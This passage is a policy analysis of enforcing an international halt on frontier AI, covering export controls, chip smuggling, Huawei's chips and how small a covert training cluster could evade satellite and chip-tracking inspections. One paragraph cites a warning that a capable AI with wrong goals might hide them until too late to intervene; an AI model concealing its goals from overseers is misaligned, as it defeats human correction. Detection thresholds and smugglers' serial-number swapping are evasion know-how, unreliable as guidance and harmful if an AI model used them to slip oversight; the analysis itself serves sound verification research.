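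Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose by a fifth that quarter. Philpot cites a specialist who says the state runs most of the country's mining, while its police pursue people who mine on the household grid. A government could likewise forbid private AI projects while continuing its own.

### Data centers in Johor and Chinese training abroad

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centers, which were using about 7 percent of its electricity. It lifted the pause in 2022 but at first approved only about 80 megawatts of new capacity. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2021 and more than 1,300 by 2024, counting sites that companies had planned but not finished. Some of this growth would have happened without the pause, because demand was rising across the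 region and Johor had cheap land. By late 2024 Johor was also restricting new data centers, rejecting nearly 30 percent of applications because of concerns about water and power.

Some of the new customers were Chinese AI companies. American export rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia.

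Bitcoin miners had to move their machines to escape the ban, while these companies moved only their data abroad and could bring a finished model home the same way. Inspectors who checked every data center in China would have missed the work.

### How AI computing differs from mining

| | Bitcoin mining | Training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Can be small; $0.7–1 million per megawatt | Often hundreds of megawatts; $8–15 million per megawatt |
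| Power supply | Can stop and restart at any time | Needs nearly constant power |
| Chips | Single-purpose machines, many of them Chinese-made, with an open resale market | Mostly designed by Nvidia, made in a few factories and subject to export controls |
| Network | Each machine works alone over an ordinary connection | Thousands of chips exchange data over very fast links |
| Staff | Technicians | Scarce researchers, who can work remotely |
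| Result | Income only while the machines run | A model that the owner can copy and keep |

The cost figures are estimates by the investment firm CoinShares, as reported by Frances (2026) in *Bitcoin News Today*. Cost, power and networking make a large AI project harder to move or spread across sites than a bitcoin mine. Miners can set up beside a remote dam and shut down when the water runs low, but an AI company that did this would leave very expensive chips idle.

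A small AI project avoids much of this disadvantage. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit that 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month, and those chips would draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, which is small for a bitcoin mine. The project would also need to stay hidden only until it finished the model, whereas a miner has to keep running to earn money.

Bitcoin mining and AI development both depend on the electricity grid. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iranian mining fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s. Philpot attributes this to power shortages and an unstable grid. An attack on power supplies could therefore stop an AI project whose chips nobody had located, but it would also cut off power to homes and hospitals.

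### States outside an AI agreement

Critics of a halt to frontier AI expect the same displacement, with states outside the agreement hosting the prohibited work. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes much of this objection. The team grants that a member state could secretly send its research to a country that nobody monitors. Even a few leading researchers who moved abroad could help a foreign program disproportionately. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, which would then press their governments not to join.

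The team's main answer, which also underlies the draft treaty, is that a coalition including the United States and China would leave outsiders with few sources of chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Members would also check who was using their data centers remotely. If Malaysia had joined, this would stop a company from doing there what it could not do at home.

For people, the team proposes that member states forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who broke the rules abroad would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for safer jobs for former AI developers. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, while those that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power.

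China's mining ban had almost none of this support. China acted alone, its miners could take their machines with them, and other countries welcomed the business. An agreement that controlled the supply of chips would start from a much stronger position. If the United States or China stayed out, however, the mining ban would be a better guide to what would happen, because companies could move to a large, well-supplied country.

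The rules for researchers look weaker than the controls on chips, because a researcher can advise a foreign laboratory without leaving home. The team admits that progress in algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, though it thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. Waiting for host countries to change their minds would also not be enough. Kazakhstan welcomed Chinese miners for about half a year before turning on them, several times as long as 1,000 H100s would need to reach the draft treaty's limit.

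## Technology denial from Cold War export controls to AI chips

A coalition that limits AI would try to keep chips away from states outside it. Western governments have restricted technology exports in this way since 1949, first to the Soviet bloc and later to China. A state that can't buy a technology may do without it, smuggle it in or build its own. The Soviet Union and China each did some of all three, so any judgment of the controls depends heavily on how good their own versions were and how far the controls had pushed them to build those versions.

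### CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

In November 1949 the United States and its main European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom eventually had 17 members. It kept three lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries without permission: weapons, nuclear equipment, and industrial goods with military uses, such as precision machine tools and computers. CoCom had no treaty behind it and couldn't punish anyone. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others, and any one of them could block the sale.

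The Americans usually wanted longer lists than the Europeans, who traded more with the East. Members cut the industrial list heavily in 1954 and 1958. Britain dropped the stricter rules for China in 1957, and others followed. In 1982, in a dispute outside CoCom, the Reagan administration forbade European firms to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months.

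In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales took place between 1982 and 1984, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities that the product was a simpler model that needed no CoCom approval. CoCom learned of the deal only because a former employee of the trading company involved wrote to it in late 1985. In 1988 Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. It is uncertain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, because its submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police also found that companies in several other member countries had made similar sales since the 1970s.

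Computers better illustrate how denial affected a whole industry. Soviet engineers had designed capable machines, such as the BESM-6 of the 1960s. But late in that decade their government decided to copy the IBM System/360, partly to run the software written for it. IBM had announced the machine in 1964, and the Soviet Union and its allies began producing their version in about 1972. They later copied American minicomputers and Intel microprocessors. Soviet agencies also bought Western machines through front companies, and in 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced American computer system on its way to Moscow.

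The Soviet bloc therefore developed a parallel computer industry, but a poor one. By the late 1980s, Western analysts typically thought it was about a decade behind. The Soviet Union had perhaps 200,000 personal computers, while the United States had more than 20 million. CoCom was only partly responsible. Soviet factories were rewarded for output rather than reliability, and copied computers were already outdated when they went into production. Soviet leaders had also wanted industrial independence since the 1930s, before CoCom existed. When Western computers became easy to buy around 1990, customers abandoned the copies and production collapsed.

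### Satellites without American parts

CoCom's members made nearly all the best versions of the technology they withheld. The United States didn't have that advantage in communications satellites, because European companies built them too. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in 1996, American companies helped China investigate the failure. Congress then moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. American manufacturers now needed State Department approval for many technical conversations with foreign customers, and launching their satellites from China became practically impossible.

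The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed a satellite without American parts and advertised it as free of American export rules. China launched several of these satellites and also developed its own, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela with the launch included. By a widely cited industry count, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent in the following decade. A slump in telecommunications and stronger European competition explain some of the decline. In 2013 Congress allowed looser rules for satellite exports to countries other than China.

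The European satellites needed American components, even though they were designed to avoid them and advertised as exempt from American export controls. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported parts without licenses, including some that ended up in these satellites. Thales Alenia Space then dropped the product.

### AI chip rules since 2022

CoCom dissolved in 1994, and no member of the body that replaced it can veto another's sales. The United States therefore acted alone in October 2022 when it barred exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, along with the tools for making advanced chips. It then spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking machines.

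American toolmakers also had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies had to withdraw only staff with American passports. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described this gap as a serious flaw in the strategy. The Dutch and Japanese companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and the West would no longer see what the factories were doing.

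| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
| October 2023 | Bans the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China | |
| April 2025 | Requires licenses for the H20, Nvidia's next such chip | |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Discourages, then restricts, H20 purchases |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case | Steers companies toward Chinese chips |
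| August 2026 | | Admits the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting chips abroad to Chinese companies | Holds back most H200s and promises countermeasures |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the July 2025 reversal by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Within weeks, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible tracking features in the H20 and were pressing companies not to buy the chip.

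The H200 has about six times the H20's processing power. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the American conditions for selling it to China, which included a 25 percent tariff, checks on buyers, and a cap on Chinese sales at half the number sold to American customers. Under these terms, China could have bought almost a million H200s. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, estimate that this was more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make that year. They also cite reports that Beijing required some companies to buy Chinese chips in a fixed proportion to foreign ones.

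In April 2026 Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any H200s (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that they had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. It then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

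The same week, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' AI training in foreign data centers. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A company that rented slightly less could still reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under six weeks, though the rule and the treaty have different purposes. The export agency also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If so, some companies that believed they were complying may have been breaking the rules.

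### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling seems to have grown quickly after the ban widened in October 2023. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that there was no public evidence of large operations before then, but that industry sources had told him they were running by early 2024. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). It estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000.

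Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with diversions reported in court cases and the press, then adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. Together, the two methods suggest that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

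By the same estimate, smugglers brought in three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The H20 ban contributed to the increase, and the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in during the three months the ban lasted. But the number of chips grew by only about two-thirds. The rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer, more powerful models.

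Epoch AI's central estimate is that investigators and reporters eventually learn of about a quarter of chip smuggling, including cases discovered long after the chips are gone. American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least half of which probably reached China. The United States can jail the smugglers, but it can't recover chips from China, where selling them is legal.

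Allen describes smugglers who prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and putting them on other machines. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement that relied on a chip register would therefore need to check more than labels. Trade records offer one cross-check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

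### Chinese chips against Nvidia's

People who think the controls backfired can point to sales in China. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them there in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). In June 2025, the US Commerce Department had predicted that China would make only 200,000 AI chips in all of 2025. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025 and about 64 percent in early 2026. World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* reports that the bank UBS expects their share to reach 88 percent by 2028.

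Defenders of the controls prefer to compare computing power.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 |
| Change from a year earlier | Up by over 80% | Down 44% |
| Power of best chip, late 2025 (Huawei = 1) | 1 | About 5 |
| Power of best chip, late 2027, as planned (Huawei = 1) | 1 | 17 |
| Total computing power made in 2026 (Nvidia = 100) | Under 4 | 100 |
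| The same in 2028, if Huawei can't get foreign memory | About 1 | 100 |

McGuire's comparison of the best chips, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, uses Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the totals in the last two rows. It also finds that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

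These figures are consistent, because a company can lead its home market while making a tiny share of the world's computing power. McGuire's forecast of Huawei's output, which assumed a million chips in 2026, has also held up fairly well. Huawei's first-half shipments put it on pace for slightly more, although those figures may include weaker models.

Some of this output also depended on foreign suppliers. In 2023 and 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million dies, the processors inside Huawei's Ascend AI chips, in breach of the controls. Huawei also had a large stockpile of foreign memory. Its recent sales therefore overstate what Chinese factories could have made alone.

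Beijing has spent heavily on its chip industry. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of just under $100 billion. The industry also receives tax breaks and local subsidies. But the fund's money is spread over many years and every kind of chip. By comparison, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, invested about $70 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, and Nvidia spent nearly $13 billion on research in the year to January 2025.

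### What China would have built without the controls

China's chip plans are older than the controls. Its national chip fund dates from 2014, and an industrial plan published the next year called for China, by 2025, to make 70 percent of the chips it used. Huawei released its first chip for training AI models in 2019. By then, American sanctions on two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, had made the plans more urgent.

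But the plans were going badly. Factories in China made about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020, against a target of 40 percent, and foreign companies owned many of those factories. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, according to Jensen Huang, then its chief executive. Chinese developers preferred its chips because they were faster and had much better software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as full of bugs and poorly documented.

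Controls on chip sales helped with this problem. Companies that couldn't buy enough from Nvidia had to make Huawei's chips work, which gave Huawei more demanding customers than eight years of subsidies had. Their engineers found the bugs and wrote the missing software. DeepSeek, for instance, has published tools that help other developers use Huawei's newest chips. Huawei's chip division now says the software obstacle has shrunk a great deal in 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

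Controls on chipmaking held back Huawei's AI chips. TSMC made them until American rules stopped it in 2020, and without those rules Huawei could have moved to each new generation of TSMC's technology. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that took over the work, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to repeat steps on older ones, which leaves more chips defective. Rhodium Group cites a report that 40 percent of the AI chips on SMIC's Huawei line worked in early 2025, up from 20 percent a year before.

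The two kinds of control can be combined in four ways:

| | China can buy Nvidia's best chips | China can't buy them |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy the best tools** | Good Chinese chips are possible, but few customers need them | Strong demand and good chips, the fastest route to self-reliance |
| **China can't buy the tools** | Weak demand and poor chips, but China gets Nvidia's computing power | Strong demand and poor chips, roughly the situation since 2022 |

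The decision to sell H200s was an attempt to move to the lower left of this table, but Beijing did not cooperate. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". That now looks less likely, since China then restricted the H200, a far better chip, for most of a year. In doing so, it gave up a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip at the time performed 60 percent as well as an H100. If that holds for every chip Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about three-quarters more computing power than those chips combined.

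Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's chips. Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit* describes a Reuters review that found over $3 billion of Chinese data-center projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, some with local government backing. So the choice of self-reliance over more computing power came more from the central government than from Chinese customers.

Under the spiral model, Beijing limited Nvidia's sales because the H20 ban showed that Washington could cut off a chip overnight. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, similarly argues that Chinese chips are slower but their supply is guaranteed. But Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, and might have limited Nvidia's sales anyway once Huawei had an alternative. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The controls probably gave Chinese chips a large market several years early,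 but also made them worse and scarcer.

### A second supply chain and a later agreement

Huawei's share of world output is tiny, and that share matters most in a race between companies, but the absolute number of chips matters more for a halt to frontier AI, as it does with hidden chips. Huawei shipped the equivalent of about 340,000 H100s in half a year, counting each of its chips as 60 percent of an H100. That is over 300 times as many as a project would need to reach the draft treaty's training limit in a month.

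Inspectors would find it harder to count chips made by SMIC and Huawei than Nvidia's. They could get records of Nvidia's chips from a few companies in the United States and Taiwan. Nvidia has also developed software that can show which country some of its newer chips are in, according to Tang and Tran. SMIC and Huawei would share their records only if Beijing told them to. American pressure has made inspection harder, because China already suspects foreign chips of containing tracking devices, and inspectors might want to put similar devices in Chinese ones. Tang and Tran warn more generally that each new monitoring condition gives China another reason to rely on its own computing power.

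The threat to cut off chips also weakens as Chinese companies replace Nvidia. In the earlier payoff model, this both lowers the penalty and makes hiding more attractive. The United States and its allies still have leverage through memory and chipmaking tools, which is why Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is so low, but they may not have it for long. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, though the prototype had not yet made working chips.

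Huawei's exports would spread the problem to other countries, though the company sells few AI chips abroad for now because it can't meet demand at home. The American rules of November 2026 require licenses for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, predicts that such rules will send Asian buyers to Chinese suppliers. State media have an obvious interest in predicting this, but satellite customers did something similar.

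China's membership would remove much of this danger, because Beijing could order its factories to report what they make and whom they sell to. A parallel supply chain can disappear once buyers have something better, as the Soviet computer industry did, but that happened because the state protecting it was collapsing. China's chipmakers have a strong government and growing sales, so a coalition could not plan on Huawei's decline. Inspectors would therefore need to count chips at SMIC's factories from the first day, as they would at TSMC's.

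## The cost of hiding a frontier AI project

Even if inspectors counted every new chip at SMIC and TSMC, they would miss any that a government had set aside before inspections began. How much a hidden project could do with those chips depends on the covert penalty, which is the speed and scale it loses by staying hidden. The smaller that penalty is, the more likely harsh threats against open projects are to produce secret ones instead.

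### What a hidden project gives up

A hidden project's biggest loss is computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. If trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9,000 MW. A hidden site that drew only 10 MW would have about 1/30 of Colossus's power and 1/900 of the 2030 system's.

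Skilled people are also scarce. According to MIRI's analysis of covert projects, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to progress. Its author guesses that if the best 500 researchers stopped work, AI algorithms would improve at about a third of their current pace. A hidden project needs some of these people or others nearly as good, and inspectors could check what a few hundred known experts are doing. China would have less trouble staffing such a project than a country that had to recruit abroad.

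A hidden project also can't sell anything. Leading AI companies pay for part of their computing with money from customers and investors, but a covert project depends on its sponsor for funding. This is a minor obstacle for a large state. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion, which the United States or China could take from its defense budget. A company or a small state would have much more trouble raising that money.

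A hidden team could still read what others published, but it could not show them its own work. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that open research makes unsafe practices easier for outsiders to spot. He also warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it was too late to intervene. In a covert project, only the staff could catch this. A government that thinks the danger is small won't see the lack of outside review as a drawback, but everyone else would share the risk. A threat that drives a project into hiding may therefore make it both slower and more dangerous.

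### How small a data center inspectors can find

Large data centers are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. They would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. An automated system for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

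Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. Smaller ones are harder to find because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and there are many more places to look. By one estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

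Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study based on public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The figure will also go out of date, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, not computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing power per watt was rising by 34 percent a year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site would hold more than 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

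Sales records help trace the chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million, or 5 percent of the total. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has asked about their holdings.

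MIRI's author expects governments with inspectors and access to company records to do better. The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape tracking under the draft treaty, but stresses that nobody knows. Where the true number falls in this range matters more under some proposed limits than others. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming the same chip speed as the earlier calculation for 1,000 H100s.

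| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 2 months |

Even at the lowest guess, a hidden project could break the draft treaty's limit within days. That breach would not be dangerous in itself, because the model would be no more capable than many that already exist. The 10^27 column is more informative. At that scale, 10,000 chips would be too slow to be useful, but 500,000 would be fast enough. These times assume that the chips work together as one system, and spreading them across many sites reduces efficiency.

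### The hidden project in Plan A

Kokotajlo and five colleagues studied covert projects in more detail for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a policy scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Companies may keep building data centers and training better models under inspection, which MIRI's draft would forbid. Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend the plan but put the chance that it happens at only 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

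Hamamoto describes how the scenario's inspectors count the world's chips. Owners of large data centers, chipmakers and their suppliers first declare their major purchases and sales. Within a year, inspectors account for the chips of everyone who holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace the chips from about 1 percent of sales, mostly because the chips were smuggled or retired. Satellite images help inspectors find half of these, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest.

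Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a slightly different figure in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent untracked. Yet the scenario's covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The table converts each published figure to the same scale.

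| Estimate | Share of world AI computing power | H100-equivalents, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that governments can't track, according to Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Most that either side could be hiding after a year of inspections | About 1% | About 2 million |
| What China could divert without giving clear evidence | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Middle estimate of that diversion | About 0.75% | 1.5 million |
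| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

The figures differ because they measure different things. Alexander's 1.5 percent is close to the worst case in the project's supplement on covert projects, which gives an 80 percent chance that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent. That estimate assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States enforces it competently. The middle estimate of 1.5 million chips does not allow for the chance that inspectors later find the project. The scenario's 500,000 is within the supplement's range but only a third of its middle estimate, so the covert project in the story is smaller than the supplement suggests.

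The hidden project has 500,000 chips, or one for every 400 in the world. About half of the world's AI computing power goes to AI research, so the project has about one chip for every 200 that legal researchers use. The gap then widens because the legal projects keep buying chips. Hamamoto reports that by 2034 the world in this scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents, or 120,000 for each one the hidden project started with.

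The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow mainly because of this shortage. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, and it is 80 percent confident that the slowdown would be between 3.5 and 8 times. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, thinks that in an unrestricted race it would take about a year to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that could seize control from humans.

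Combining these two estimates gives a rough figure for the delay. If China hid 3 million chips, the 100 million used for legal research would outnumber them 33 to 1. That gap equals about one and a half tenfold cuts in chips, and each tenfold cut makes the process 6 times slower, so the total slowdown would be 6^1.5, or about 15 times. What takes one year with the legal chips would take about 15 with the hidden ones, or anywhere from 7 to 24 across the team's range. This fits Alexander's statement that a project with the untracked 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade". With 500,000 chips, the same method gives about 60 years.

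But in a race, the research chips would be split among several companies. The one-year estimate describes the leading project, so the leader's share of the chips may be a fairer comparison. The last column assumes this share is a fifth, which is an invented figure.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed, compared with all research chips | Years needed, compared with a leader's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
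| 500,000 | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 million | 26 | 7 to 8 |
| 3 million | 15 | 4 to 5 |

On this comparison, a project with 500,000 chips still needs well over a decade, but one with 1.5 million, the supplement's middle estimate, doesn't. The claim that a cheater would need more than ten years therefore depends on how many chips the inspectors miss. It also applies a rule about tenfold cuts to much larger cuts. The team reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the current pace of software progress is the largest source of doubt.

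The plan also relies on protecting the most advanced models from theft. A team that stole one would skip years of work, even if it had few chips. In the scenario, governments soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and they allow training to resume in January 2030. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how early anyone could know that theft can be prevented.

A slow project is also easier to catch. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, they have a 27 percent chance of finding it within three years and a 65 percent chance within ten. Reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data might raise those odds during the 2030s. Neither technology is ready, so this argument is weaker than the one about chips.

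Growth in legal computing leaves a secret cheater behind, but it also gives more computing power to a government that openly breaks the agreement. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, objects that this growth adds "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly turn all the new data centers to a race for superintelligence. In response, the plan calls for destroying the new data centers if that happens.

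### Why hiding might cost less

Some AI research needs very little hardware. MIRI cites an early study which found that researchers had developed about two-thirds of the recent algorithmic improvements it examined with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Limits on chips alone would stop only the remaining third. However, the study gives every improvement equal weight, and the few that need a lot of hardware may account for most of the progress. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader claimed, without giving evidence there, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

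MIRI's author adds that researchers usually have to confirm a promising idea in a large training run. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check the code of any monitored run above 10^22 FLOP for methods not on an approved list. This would stop a secret team from testing its ideas on legal chips, but a team with 10,000 hidden chips could still complete a run of that size in under an hour.

Hidden teams can also use other people's discoveries. Plan A would make almost all AI research public, so a covert project could read about the best laboratories' methods. The AI Futures Project would therefore restrict improvements in algorithms and let legal AI advance mainly through larger data centers, because algorithms spread to secret projects more easily than chips do. Critics reply that a secret team could rediscover the forbidden methods itself.

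One of these critics would also restrict publication and let only vetted researchers learn about advances, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments, the two best able to run a covert project, would then both know the most efficient methods. Secrecy would keep dangerous knowledge from small groups but would do little about the states an agreement most needs to restrain.

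Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a project needs. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes a million chips to train today would take 10,000 in a little over four years, few enough that satellites may miss them. If research restrictions slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year, the same drop would take more than eleven years. Alexander expects that dangerous AI will eventually need only the kind of hardware universities own, and that no agreement without trust could survive this.

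AI that can do AI research would remove most of a hidden project's disadvantage in staff, because a team with a capable model could use its chips to run more researchers. MIRI's argument about watching 500 experts works only while humans drive progress, which its author gives as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. Under Plan A, the secret team would still fall behind, because legal projects could run AI researchers on hundreds of times as many chips. Under a halt, legal projects would not be using their chips this way.

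Whether legal AI keeps advancing affects the covert penalty more than any detail of the hidden project. In Plan A, a cheater that needs 15 years to build a powerful system finishes long after others have built better ones. Under MIRI's draft, legal AI stays roughly where it was when the halt began, so the same cheater may finish first. Governments would also know less about what a secret project might have achieved. To estimate this, some of MIRI's critics suggest running a supervised project with the same number of chips. The author is undecided, sometimes comparing the idea to ordinary security testing and sometimes to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff".

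### When a harsher penalty favors hiding

In the earlier payoff model, k is the share of the capability's value that a hidden project keeps, and d is the chance that others find it in time. The other numbers stay the same, with the capability worth 100, compliance worth 10, and no punishment for states that comply. Open defiance stops being better than compliance once the penalty reaches 40. At that penalty, if hiding is worth more than 10 to the state, the threat that stops open defiance pushes the project into hiding. If hiding is worth less, the state complies.

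The values of k and d below are illustrations that roughly follow the published estimates, since nobody has measured either one.

| Hidden project | k | d | Penalties at which hiding is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 500,000 chips, ten years | 0.05 | 0.65 | None |
| Halt, 100,000 chips, today's methods | 0.3 | 0.5 | None |
| Halt, 10,000 chips, today's methods | 0.1 | 0.2 | None |
| Halt, 10,000 chips, much better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.2 | About 23 to 110 |
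| Halt, 10,000 chips, AI does the research | 0.6 | 0.2 | About 3 to 190 |

In the first three rows, threats work as the deterrence model predicts. A large project is too easy to find and a small one achieves too little, so the state complies once the penalty passes 40. In the last two rows, a small project is enough. With much better algorithms, the state defies the threat openly at a penalty of 20, hides at 60, and complies only above 110. If AI does the research, the state already hides at 20 and complies only above 190.

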